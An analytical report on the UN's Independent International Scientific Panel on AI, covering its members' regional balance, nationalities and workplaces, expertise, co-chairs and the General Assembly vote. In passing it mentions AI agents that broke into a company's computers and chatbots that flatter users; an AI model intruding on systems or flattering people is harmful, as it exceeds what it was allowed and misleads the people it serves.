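| Africa (8) | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia), Tegawendé Bissyandé (Burkina Faso), Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal), Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde), Mennatallah El-Assady (Egypt), Vukosi Marivate (South Africa), Joyce Nakatumba Nabende (Uganda), Rita Orji (Nigeria) |
| Asia-Pacific (10) | Tuka Alhanai (United Arab Emirates), Hoda Heidari (Iran), Juho Kim (South Korea), Bilal Mateen (Pakistan), Yutaka Matsuo (Japan), Balaraman Ravindran (India), Maria Ressa (Philippines), Haitao Song (China), Leslie Teo (Singapore), Jian Wang (China) |
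| Eastern Europe (3) | Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia), Andrei Neznamov (Russia), Piotr Sankowski (Poland) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (4) | Loreto Bravo (Chile), Carlos Coello Coello (Mexico), Teresa Ludermir (Brazil), Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis) |
| Western Europe and others (15) | Joëlle Barral (France), Yoshua Bengio (Canada), Mark Coeckelbergh (Belgium), Melahat Bilge Demirköz (Türkiye), Anna Korhonen (Finland), Vipin Kumar (United States), Sonia Livingstone (United Kingdom), Qinghua Lu (Australia), Maximilian Nickel (Germany), Román Orús (Spain), Martha Palmer (United States), Johanna Pirker (Austria), Lior Rokach (Israel), Silvio Savarese (Italy), Bernhard Schölkopf (Germany) |

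The groups are those in the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*. Türkiye takes part in both the Asia-Pacific and Western groups but belongs only to the Western one for elections. Moving Demirköz to Asia-Pacific would change the two groups' totals to 11 and 14. The United States is formally in no group, but the UN treats it as Western for elections.

### Is the list regionally balanced?

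The UN General Assembly asked for "balanced geographic representation" but gave no formula, so whether the panel is balanced depends on the measure used. The table uses the number of states in each group and the group's estimated population in 2026.

| Regional group | Member states | Share of states | Share of world population | Share of the Panel | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 19% | 20% | 5 of 8 |
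| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 57% | 25% | 3 of 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 4% | 7.5% | 1 of 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 8% | 10% | 3 of 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 12% | 37.5% | 7 of 15 |

The Western group has more places than its share of states would give it, and every other group has fewer. If Guterres had divided the 40 places in proportion to the number of states in each group, the Western group would have received 6 instead of 15. Africa and Asia-Pacific would have received 11 each, Latin America and the Caribbean 7, and Eastern Europe 5.

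Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe each have a slightly larger share of the places than of the world's population, and only Asia-Pacific has a smaller share. Asia-Pacific has one member for every 476 million people, compared with one for every 64 million in the Western group. The limit of two members per nationality explains part of this gap, because India and China have about a third of the world's population but could have had at most four members between them. They have three. The limit does not explain why Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, has no member, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000, has one.

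Neither measure quite suits a scientific body, because a panel chosen mainly for expertise would probably lean towards countries with rich universities. Still, the Western group's 15 of 40 members is a large share by UN standards. In the Human Rights Council, where states hold the seats, the group has 7 of 47, and in the Economic and Social Council it has 13 of 54. If each group had eight seats, as in the zero draft's Advisory Committee, Africa would have as many members as it has now and the Western group would have seven fewer.

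Guterres called the members "geographically diverse and gender-balanced", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They are diverse, with 37 nationalities, but it is debatable whether they are geographically balanced, as the Assembly had asked. The Group of 77, which represents most of the countries with too few places, still welcomed the list on the day of the vote.

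The UN counts 19 women among the 40 members, one short of half. Women also make up half of the 22 members from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Rahimi-Midani had warned that the gender-balance requirement could become a "checkbox exercise", and that women had to shape the outcome and not just be present. The members chose Maria Ressa as one of two co-chairs, which partly addresses that concern.

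### The limits in practice

Guterres chose members from 37 countries, nearly double the required minimum of 20 nationalities. China, the United States and Germany have two members each, the most the rules allow. China and the United States are unsurprising choices because they are the two leading powers in AI. Germany is less obvious, because Britain, France, Canada and India have only one member each. Guterres also limited each of the other 34 countries to one member, which the Assembly had not required.

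The panel could also have no more than two members with the same affiliation, and two universities reached that limit. Dieng and Korolova both teach at Princeton University, and El-Assady and Schölkopf both teach at ETH Zürich, a technical university in Switzerland. No other organisation appears as a current workplace in more than one member's biography.

But the Assembly did not define "affiliation", and many members have more than one. Schölkopf, for example, also works at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, which he helped to found. If only a person's main employer counts, ETH Zürich may have only one of the two members it is allowed. A stricter reading would count every post, including adjunct and visiting ones. The UN has not said which reading it used, but the list meets the limit either way.

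Neither limit restricts how many members may work in one country. A panel of 40 people employed by 20 American universities would have met both limits, as long as its members held at least 20 nationalities between them.

### How does the UN count people with two nationalities?

The resolution has no rule on this, and neither the UN's open call nor its FAQ adds one.

Rita Orji, a computer scientist who grew up in Nigeria and works in Canada, is a citizen of both countries. The UN lists her under Nigeria, but her employer, Dalhousie University, describes her as "one of only two Canadians" on the Panel in *Dal researcher appointed to UN’s new scientific panel on artificial intelligence* (2026). Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public agency that supports research in developing countries, names Orji and Bengio as the two in *AI for Development research partners appointed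 to the UN’s new expert panel*. Canada therefore has one member by the UN's list and two by the Canadian institutions' count. Both numbers are within the limit, so her case does not show how the UN counts dual citizens.

Maria Ressa is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, which already has two other members, Kumar and Palmer. If every nationality counted, the Panel would have three Americans, one more than the resolution allows. The UN therefore seems to have counted one nationality per person, unless it overlooked the problem. It is not clear whether applicants could choose which one.

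If the UN counts only one nationality, a second nationality is more likely to help an applicant than to hurt, contrary to Rahimi-Midani's worry. An applicant with American and Ghanaian citizenship could join the Panel as its only Ghanaian instead of competing with every other American for two places.

A much harsher count also depends on dual nationality. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), puts more than two thirds of the members, or at least 27 people, in the Global North by first or second nationality. The UN's list yields at most 21, even with Russia, Singapore and Türkiye counted as part of the North. At least six of the other 19 members would then need a second nationality from the North. Orji and Ressa have one, but the essay does not name any members who do. The claim may be true, but the essay does not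 show that it is. The essay also gives the number of countries as 40 instead of 37.

### Where do the members work?

According to the UN's short biographies and, for Bissyandé, IDRC, at least ten members work outside their country of nationality. Four more have ties both to their country of nationality and abroad.

| Member | Nationality on the UN's list | Place of work |
|---|---|---|
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | United States (Princeton) |
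| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | Switzerland (ETH Zürich) |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Canada (Dalhousie) |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Kenya (Microsoft) |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | United States (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | United States (Washington University in St. Louis) |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | United States (Princeton) |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | Austria (Vienna) |
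| Anna Korhonen | Finland | United Kingdom (Cambridge) |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | United States (Salesforce, Stanford) |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | Burkina Faso and Luxembourg |
| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Philippines and United States (Rappler, Columbia) |
| Johanna Pirker | Austria | Austria and Germany |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Germany and Switzerland |

Another 21 members work in their own country. The biographies of the other five (Coello Coello, Dramé, Mateen, Nickel and Song) do not give a location.

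Six members from Africa, the Middle East and the Caribbean hold posts at universities in North America or Europe: Dieng, El-Assady, Heidari, Orji, Ottley and Bissyandé. The Western members who work abroad all appear to do so in other Western countries.

Sorting the members by workplace raises the Western group from 15 members to at least 21, more than half the Panel, and perhaps to 25. It lowers Africa's total from eight to between three and five. These ranges assume that Coello Coello and Song work in their own countries and that Nickel works in a Western one. The exact figures depend on where Dramé and Mateen work, and on which of two countries Bissyandé and Ressa are each counted in.

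Kherroubi Garcia (2026), who runs a network on responsible AI, published a similar count in *Tech Futures* four days after the appointment, giving each member a single location. He counted nine members working in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and three in Africa, with the 40 members working in 26 countries overall. He concludes that the Panel is "more representative of the Global North than the global majority". His American total looks a little high, though his conclusion does not depend on the difference. According to the biographies, seven members work wholly in the United States. He probably also counted Nickel and Ressa, who teaches at Columbia but co-founded her news site, Rappler, in the Philippines.

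Women account for most of the shift. Of the 11 women from Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America and the Caribbean, five work entirely in North America or Europe. None of the 11 men from those regions clearly does, although Bissyandé does in part and Mateen may. Without these five women, the three regions would have six women among 17 members. Perhaps the UN favoured candidates who improved both the regional and the gender balance, and found many of them at Western universities, but the numbers are too small to prove it.

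### Should nationality count as representation?

The UN's FAQ says that the Panel "does not represent any single country or group of countries", but also that representation is "built into its design" and that historically underrepresented regions will have a voice. These statements can both be true, since a member may bring experience from a country without taking instructions from its government. Many people still treat the seats as national ones. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak ran the headline *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026), and the UN's own office in India announced the appointments under the title *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*.

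There are good reasons to go by nationality. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments give political legitimacy to institutions they see as "representative of diverse national contexts". A Senegalese minister may well take a report more seriously if a Senegalese scientist helped write it, wherever she teaches. Nationality is also fairly stable, whereas a professor can change universities during a three-year term.

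Kherroubi Garcia criticizes the numbers, but he also writes that members who moved "do not automatically shed the aspects of their identities" that tie them to the countries they came from, and he thinks science gains from their experience of both places. For example, the African Academy of Sciences' *AAS Fellow Dr Rita Orji Appointed to UN Scientific Panel* stresses Orji's attention to underserved communities and the Global South, which she has maintained while working at a university in Nova Scotia. Bissyandé, who has posts on two continents, promised to bring "the realities and aspirations of our communities" to the Panel.

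A rule based on workplace would also have odd results. It would count a Dutch engineer on a two-year contract in Nairobi as Kenyan, and it would penalize researchers for leaving countries that could not fund their work.

The Envoy essay objects that the Panel includes the South through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity", because members' nationalities put countries on the list without including those countries' universities and laboratories. Its author saw the same thing at the IAEA, where senior officials came from developing countries that had few nuclear specialists at home.

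Conditions in members' home countries also matter for the Panel's subject. Danish (2026), who works at the South Centre, a think tank for developing countries, writes in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that most developing countries have limited digital infrastructure, skills and data governance, and that global averages hide much of what their governments need to know. He is discussing the Panel's agenda, not its membership, but if he is right, someone who has to train models in Kampala with too few computers will probably notice gaps in the research that a colleague at Princeton would miss.

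"Systemic capacity" is a demanding test, though, and even the members who work in Africa would struggle to pass it. Marivate and Nabende lead laboratories at public universities, but those laboratories are part of a programme run by IDRC and the British foreign ministry. Tadesse's laboratory belongs to Microsoft. Guterres had to choose from the people who applied, and he could not create the universities that would have kept more of them in their home countries.

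Limiting members by nationality stops any one state from filling the Panel with its citizens. But nationality is a much weaker guide to where the members' knowledge of AI in daily use comes from, and the UN would give a fairer picture if it published counts by both nationality and country of work. Governments could also limit how many members work in any one country when they review the Panel in 2027. A limit of five would have left most of the list unchanged, but at least two of the seven members who work wholly in the United States would have lost their places. Five of those seven come from other countries.

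## What do the members work on, and who are the best known?

Most of the 40 members are computer scientists. Going by their UN biographies, 18 work mainly on AI methods, 16 apply AI or build systems with it, and six study its ethics, regulation or effects on society. Two or three specialise in AI safety. One is an economist, and no biography mentions legal training. The two most famous members, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, co-chair the Panel.

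### The six fields Guterres named

On 4 February Guterres told reporters that his candidates had "deep expertise across disciplines" and listed six fields as examples, without saying which people he had in mind. The table matches members to those fields using the short biography the United Nations publishes for each member.

| Field | Members whose biographies fit |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Alhanai, Heidari, Ludermir, Rokach and Schölkopf by name; at least a dozen others do similar research |
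| Data governance | Nobody by name |
| Public health | Mateen; Barral and Rokach work on healthcare |
| Cybersecurity | Rokach |
| Childhood development | Livingstone, who works on children's rights |
| Human rights | Livingstone and Ressa |

Five people account for the last four fields, so the expertise is less evenly spread than Guterres made it sound. Lior Rokach, a professor at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, is the only member whose biography mentions cybersecurity, and he also works on healthcare and bioinformatics. Cybersecurity soon proved important, because the Panel's first thematic brief dealt with AI agents that had broken into a company's computers.

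Most of the panel's expertise in public health comes from Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician and is now chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. He has led more than $250 million of research and projects in digital health and AI. Joëlle Barral leads healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, but her expertise is in imaging and robotics, which are closer to hospital medicine than to public health.

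Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's rights in digital settings, which "childhood development" describes only loosely. She has published 23 books. The panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cites a chapter she co-wrote on how generative AI could respect those rights. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that "several members" worked on child safety and human rights, but only Livingstone's biography mentions children.

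Data governance, the rules on who may collect, share and use data, is the hardest of the six to find. Four biographies (Neznamov's, Nickel's, Song's and Teo's) mention governance, but none mentions data governance. Loreto Bravo and Vukosi Marivate lead data science institutes, but data science is the analysis of data, a different skill from deciding who should have access to it.

Language is one of the Panel's strengths, though Guterres left it out. Anna Korhonen and Martha Palmer both do research on it. Leslie Teo leads the development of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, and Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had given languages significant attention in its first report.

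The biographies are a rough guide to the members' work, because most are only two or three sentences long. Schölkopf's mentions machine learning and causal inference, while MPI-IS's *Bernhard Schölkopf elected for UN AI Scientific Panel*, a notice from his institute in Tübingen, adds that his methods have applications in medicine, biology and robotics. Tegawendé Bissyandé's does not mention security, but he told AI4D, a network for AI research in developing countries, that he would push for assessments that cover AI safety and security. Someone on the Panel may therefore know a field that none of the biographies mention.

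### Sorting the members by the UN's three headings

The UN groups the members' backgrounds under three headings but does not say who belongs under which. The table below puts each member under one heading, according to the work that takes up most of his or her biography:

- Research on AI methods, or on how people interact with computers, counts as core technical AI.
- Using AI in another field, building products or computing infrastructure, and making AI safe all count as applied AI, safety and infrastructure.
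- Work on rights, ethics, regulation or social effects counts as policy, ethics and impact.

A question mark means that the member could reasonably go under another heading.

| Heading | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Core technical AI | 18 | Alhanai (?), Bengio (?), Bravo, Coello Coello, El-Assady (?), Heidari (?), Kim (?), Korhonen, Ludermir, Matsuo, Nakatumba Nabende, Ottley (?), Palmer, Pirker (?), Ravindran (?), Sankowski, Savarese, Schölkopf |
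| Applied AI, safety and infrastructure | 16 | Abebe Tadesse, Barral, Bissyandé (?), Demirköz, Dieng, Dramé, Kumar, Lu, Marivate (?), Mateen, Nickel (?), Orús, Rokach, Song (?), Teo, Wang |
| Policy, ethics and impact | 6 | Coeckelbergh, Korolova, Livingstone, Neznamov, Orji (?), Ressa |

Some members are hard to place under the three headings. El-Assady, Kim and Ottley study how people work with computers, which fits none of the three very well. Pirker's biography lists her as a professor of computer science but doesn't include her research subject. Hoda Heidari has a joint post in machine learning and "societal computing", and Balaraman Ravindran heads a centre for responsible AI but also works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

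These choices do not affect the main result. Even if Heidari, Ravindran, Nickel and Song all moved to the third heading, it would have only ten members, a quarter of the Panel. That is a small share for a body whose subject includes AI's impacts on society, though several of the technical members study those impacts too. The biographies of Lu, Ludermir, Orji and Ravindran mention "responsible AI", a loose term for work on making systems fair, safe and accountable.

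Mennatallah El-Assady, who works on visualisation, describes the Panel's approach as broader than its members' job titles suggest. "We are not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field," she says in NE Herald's *Putting humans at the centre*. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, also thinks the members can combine knowledge of the most advanced systems with analysis of how those systems affect society.

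### How many members work on AI safety?

Only two members clearly work mainly on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to develop safer kinds of AI. Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on alignment and on the democratic governance of the most advanced models. Qinghua Lu, of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, may be a third. She works on engineering responsible AI and contributes to national and international safety efforts.

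The UN has also changed how it classifies AI safety. The open call listed safety as one of the core AI fields, alongside machine learning and robotics, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN now groups it with applied AI and infrastructure. Most of the people under that heading apply AI to subjects such as health, physics or coastlines, so counting safety researchers from the headings alone will overestimate their number.

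The Panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI. Only two or three members specialize in this subject, but the Panel did not have to work out that conclusion from scratch. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had drawn on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks that Bengio had chaired. This was a sensible way to save time, and many researchers contributed to the safety report. But because the Panel relied on earlier work led by its own co-chair, the two reports are weaker as independent confirmation of each other than they might appear.

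### Economics, law and other thin subjects

Ressa described the members to the Assembly as "physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers, economists". The biographies show two physicists (Demirköz and Orús), but only one philosopher (Mark Coeckelbergh), one journalist (Ressa herself), one physician (Mateen) and one economist (Teo, formerly chief economist of GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves). No biography mentions a law degree or legal practice, though the lawyer she meant may be Andrei Neznamov, who chairs Russia's AI ethics commission.

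The shortage of economists is the more awkward of the two. One of the Panel's seven working groups deals with economic implications, and governments keep asking about jobs. At the June briefing, Bangladesh asked how the Panel would address the risk to workers in freelancing, garments and outsourced office work. In July, the Panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and the first two were productivity and the labour market.

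More economists would not have filled those gaps, because the Panel only reviews existing research and the studies disagree. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely because they rest on different assumptions about how fast companies will adopt it and how many new tasks it will create. But someone has to judge which assumptions are reasonable. That is specialist work, and the Panel has one obvious candidate for it, who currently runs a language model project.

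Law will matter more in the Panel's future work, which includes proposed thematic briefs on AI in legal and judicial systems and on how well existing governance instruments work. The members wrote the first report in about three months and left wider consultation for later. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a regular way of consulting outside experts.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that experts in poorer countries may not have the resources for unpaid panel work, which would threaten the quality of the research. It also asks whether the UN wants the best possible science or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. The worry about resources looks exaggerated now that more than 2,600 people have applied for 40 unpaid places. The question about the UN's aims assumes that representation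 lowers quality, but on some subjects it raises it. A panel with nobody who worked on African languages would probably have written a worse report about them.

### Who got the attention?

International reports of the list led with Ressa and Bengio, the two members readers might have heard of. CTV News named them first, then Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Tuka Alhanai was also mentioned often, but mostly in the press of her own country, the United Arab Emirates. Aletihad's *UAE joins UN independent scientific panel on AI* (2026), a report from the state news agency, names only her among the 40 members.

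Ressa, the co-founder of Rappler, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov. Her reporting on how social media platforms spread disinformation and help authoritarian governments control what people know is relevant to her appointment. She has also been a target herself, and told the Assembly that at one point she received an average of 90 hate messages an hour and that legal cases followed. AI makes such campaigns cheaper, because one person can now produce and target persuasive messages in large numbers.

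She mainly argues that people who cannot agree on facts cannot solve any other problem, including climate change. This overlaps with the subject of the Panel's working group on human rights, information and democracy. She does not claim to be a scientist, and she described the Panel's internal debates as "a very humbling experience for a journalist".

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. The UN calls him the world's most cited computer scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In deep learning, a network with many layers of simple units adjusts itself until it recognises patterns in data. Today's chatbots and image generators all depend on deep learning.

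He helped invent the technology, so companies cannot easily dismiss him as an outsider. Before his appointment to the Panel, he had also done a job much like it as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, where he got a large group of experts to agree on a summary of the evidence. His later work at LawZero gives him a clear position in a dispute the Panel has to assess, over how likely AI is to escape human control.

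Alhanai is much less famous. She is an assistant professor of computer engineering at New York University Abu Dhabi, according to The National's *UN AI panel prepares findings amid unprecedented technology boom*. Her group works on robust machine learning systems, which keep working when conditions change, and on using them to support sensitive human decisions. She is also a founding partner of Ghamut, which sells AI services.

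Her most relevant publication may be a 2025 paper on African languages with little digital text, which she wrote with five colleagues. They built new tests for language models in these languages and tried to improve the models' performance with further training and cultural adjustments. The Panel cites the paper in its first report. At the June briefing, the Emirati representative said the UAE was "very, very proud" to have her on the Panel.

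### How did the members choose their co-chairs?

The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs online on 3 March 2026, 19 days after their appointment. Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, met the rule that one co-chair come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members also chose one man and one woman.

The May 2025 draft, according to CADE, provided for two co-chairs and three vice-chairs drawn from the five regional groups, presumably one from each. In June the negotiators replaced this with the rule on developed and developing countries and changed the number of vice-chairs to "up to three". As a result, members from Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe lost a guaranteed place in the leadership.

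The UN does not appear to have published a vote count or the names of other candidates. Ressa later said that the members had not really known each other beforehand, though four of them belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Reputation therefore probably mattered a lot in the election, which was held at an online meeting, and no other member had a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

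The Panel seems to have no vice-chairs. The UN's list of members in late September 2026 named only the two co-chairs as officers, as did the Panel's July report. The rules allow "up to three" vice-chairs, so having none is permitted, but it means three of the five regional groups have no elected officer.

Volunteers do much of the work that vice-chairs might have done. Each of the seven working groups has a facilitator, who keeps it on schedule, circulates drafts and raises problems at the weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Bengio told the Assembly that facilitators had no extra say over the content. Members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most, and they could read all the other groups' drafts. After the meeting in Madrid, at least one volunteer from each group joined a small editorial team to handle urgent decisions.

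### Should a journalist co-chair a scientific panel?

One can easily make a case against Ressa. The Assembly asked for "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, and her expertise is in reporting. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that their role was scientific (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). A co-chair also speaks for the Panel in public, where people can confuse a finding with an appeal.

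Some of Ressa's remarks support this concern. In June, Bengio told governments that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. Soon afterwards, Ressa told them that policy was their job, but then added, according to the UN's automatic transcript, "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She ended by calling on them to have the courage to act. This was probably a slip rather than a claim to new powers, but a government looking for reasons to ignore the Panel could use it.

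None of the governments that spoke at that briefing objected to her. India insisted on the Panel's "independent scientific and technical character" but did not mention her profession, and several other governments praised both co-chairs.

There are also good reasons for choosing Ressa. The "related fields" in the open call included the effects of AI on society, one of which she has spent years investigating. The Panel writes for diplomats and the public, most of whom will never read a machine learning paper. Ressa said the members had organised their report around the questions people were asking rather than academic convention. The members, most of them scientists, elected her. She also shares the post with Bengio, so nobody has to rely on her for the technical judgements.

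### Does Bengio's focus on catastrophic risk distort the Panel's work?

Bengio has attracted more criticism than Ressa. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that Bengio's concern with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity, has shaped the Panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, begins by comparing that definition with an earlier one. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The Panel describes them as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who set their goals.

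Salvaggio thinks this has practical consequences. For example, the Panel writes that chatbots have developed sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He replies that companies strengthened the habit by training the chatbots on human ratings, and that executives then released them. A minister who reads the Panel's version might ask how to control the chatbot rather than who approved it. He adds that warnings about all-powerful AI are "free advertising" for the companies that sell it, and that the report barely mentions the people responsible for the harms Ressa documented.

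Salvaggio is right that the wording hides the developers' role, but the link to Bengio is weak. By his own account, the OECD dropped "human-defined" in November 2023, more than two years before Bengio joined the Panel. Even if warnings help to sell AI, that doesn't affect whether they are true.

The Panel's report also focuses less on catastrophe than Bengio's public statements might suggest. Its summary of risks begins with harms that are already happening, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs. Loss of control comes later, in a passage about the future. The Panel also gives developers some attention, stating directly that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

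Bengio stresses the worst cases. In the United Nations (2026) press release for the report, he said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa's statement in the same release was about as strong. She called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. So a different co-chair from the developed world might not have changed the tone much.

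Several governments want more attention to AI's benefits. At the June briefing, India said risks should not become the Panel's "sole focus" and asked for equal attention to how developing countries could use AI. South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", and Morocco asked the Panel to explain what AI could do for development. Ressa replied that the members had argued about this, and that those from the Global South had a strong voice in looking for opportunities. In its report, the Panel promises to evaluate the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism".

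In his defence, Bengio told the Assembly that nobody can predict AI's progress, which could stop or continue at its current speed. He argued that governments should prepare for all of these scenarios and give more weight to risks with very high stakes, even while the evidence is incomplete. This is ordinary risk management, and it does not require believing that a catastrophe is likely. But how much to spend on a severe risk of unknown probability is partly a political choice, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Bengio did tell the delegates that he was giving his own opinion when he called these future scenarios a collective "blind spot".

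The Panel's procedures also limit what he can do. Any member may challenge a sentence, and before publication each of the 40 could record disagreement at the end of the report, though nobody did. Ressa said that the need for consensus had pushed the text towards the centre, and that governments would therefore be reading "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, the other members moderated the co-chairs' views more than they adopted them.

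Salvaggio wrote in July, before the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in made Bengio's worries about control harder to dismiss as speculation. It also fits part of Salvaggio's argument, because both of the Panel's explanations for it, neglected security and the way developers train agents, involve human decisions.

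## How did the General Assembly approve the list, and who objected?

The General Assembly appointed all 40 members in a single vote on 12 February 2026, with 117 states in favour, 2 against and 2 abstaining. 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not take part. The United States objected mainly to the Panel's existence, and Ukraine objected to one of its members. Paraguay, which voted against the list, and Tunisia, which abstained, do not seem to have given reasons.

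### The meeting

The Assembly dealt with the Panel at an afternoon meeting that lasted 41 minutes, according to the United Nations entry for the broadcast. The United Nations summary of the meeting gives this order of events:

1. The Assembly appointed a Mexican and an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, which checks how well UN bodies are run. Nobody asked for a vote.
2. The Assembly turned to the note in which Guterres had recommended the 40 names. The US representative objected to the Panel and asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice.
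3. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, expressed regret that there would be a vote.
4. The states voted, and the members' terms began the same day.
5. Representatives of Spain, El Salvador, Cyprus, the United Kingdom, China, Iran, Ukraine and Mexico then spoke.

Without the American request, the Assembly would probably have appointed the Panel as it had just appointed the two inspectors. The United States could have let the list through and objected in a speech. Instead it made every other government in the room take a public position, and only Paraguay voted with it. AP reported in Newsday that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

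### How strong was the majority?

The list won the votes of 117 states, which is 97 per cent of the 121 that took part and 61 per cent of all 193 members. The Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority of the yes and no votes, so the list would have passed even if the other 72 states had all voted against it.

The UN's summary names the four states that voted against or abstained, but not those that cast no vote. Some delegations were probably absent, and others may have chosen not to vote. A few may have been ineligible, because a state that falls two years behind on its UN dues loses its vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that limit.

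Low turnout is not unusual. On the day in August 2025 when the Assembly created the Panel, 59 states took no part in a recorded vote on an unrelated text.

Many of the absent states must have been developing countries. The Group of 77 supported the list in a statement on behalf of its 134 members. But if all 27 EU states voted in favour, at most 90 of the yes votes came from the Group, so at least 44 of its members did not vote yes. Paraguay and Tunisia were two of these. The rest were absent, perhaps because small missions in New York cannot staff every meeting.

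At least 81 of the 117 votes in favour came from countries with no national on the Panel. Only 37 countries have a member, and one of them, the United States, did not vote in favour.

### One vote on 40 people

The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not reject one of the 40 people and accept the other 39. Mexico's representative said he very much regretted that a state had requested a vote on the whole list.

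This put Ukraine in an awkward position because it supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, over his links to Russian state institutions. Ukraine was one of 15 countries outside the EU that joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel. Voting yes would have helped appoint Neznamov, while voting no would have counted against 39 people Ukraine did not object to and put it beside the United States in opposing a body it wanted. Ukraine abstained and explained why.

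The American request for a vote may have helped Ukraine. If the Assembly had appointed the members without a vote, Ukraine could have criticised Neznamov in a speech but could not have abstained.

A vote on each name would also have had drawbacks. The Assembly had fixed the Panel's size at 40, so Guterres would have had to replace anyone who lost. Governments could have traded votes or singled out scientists from rival countries, and an Israeli, an Iranian or a Russian might have had trouble winning a majority however good their work was. The single vote protected the members from this, but it also meant that a government with a serious complaint about one person could not vote against that person alone.

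### The American case against the Panel

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, made three main arguments besides the complaint about transparency. The first was that the Panel and the Global Dialogue were "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition between states.

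Her second argument was about sovereignty. She told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." She said that the United States, as the world leader in AI, intended to speed up innovation, build more infrastructure and work with "like-minded nations" that shared its values. She warned that international bodies "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" that want to spread their model of surveillance and control, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to such bodies.

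The argument about the mandate is weak when applied only to the Panel, because the UN General Assembly limited the Panel to "non-prescriptive" reports, and no government cedes authority by receiving a summary of research. Lovelace's list of core missions was also selective. The UN Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation in economic, social, educational and health matters, and a yearly report on AI easily fits that description.

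She had a better case about where the Panel might lead. In its statement that day, the Group of 77 called for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI and for technology transfer to developing countries. Spain's representative said AI required "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". At the June briefing, according to the UN's automatic transcript, the Group asked the co-chairs whether their report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and how to address intellectual property barriers. American companies own much of that intellectual property. So a good number of governments hope that the Panel's work will feed into rules, and some of those rules could cost the United States money. But such rules would need a separate negotiation, which the United States could refuse to join.

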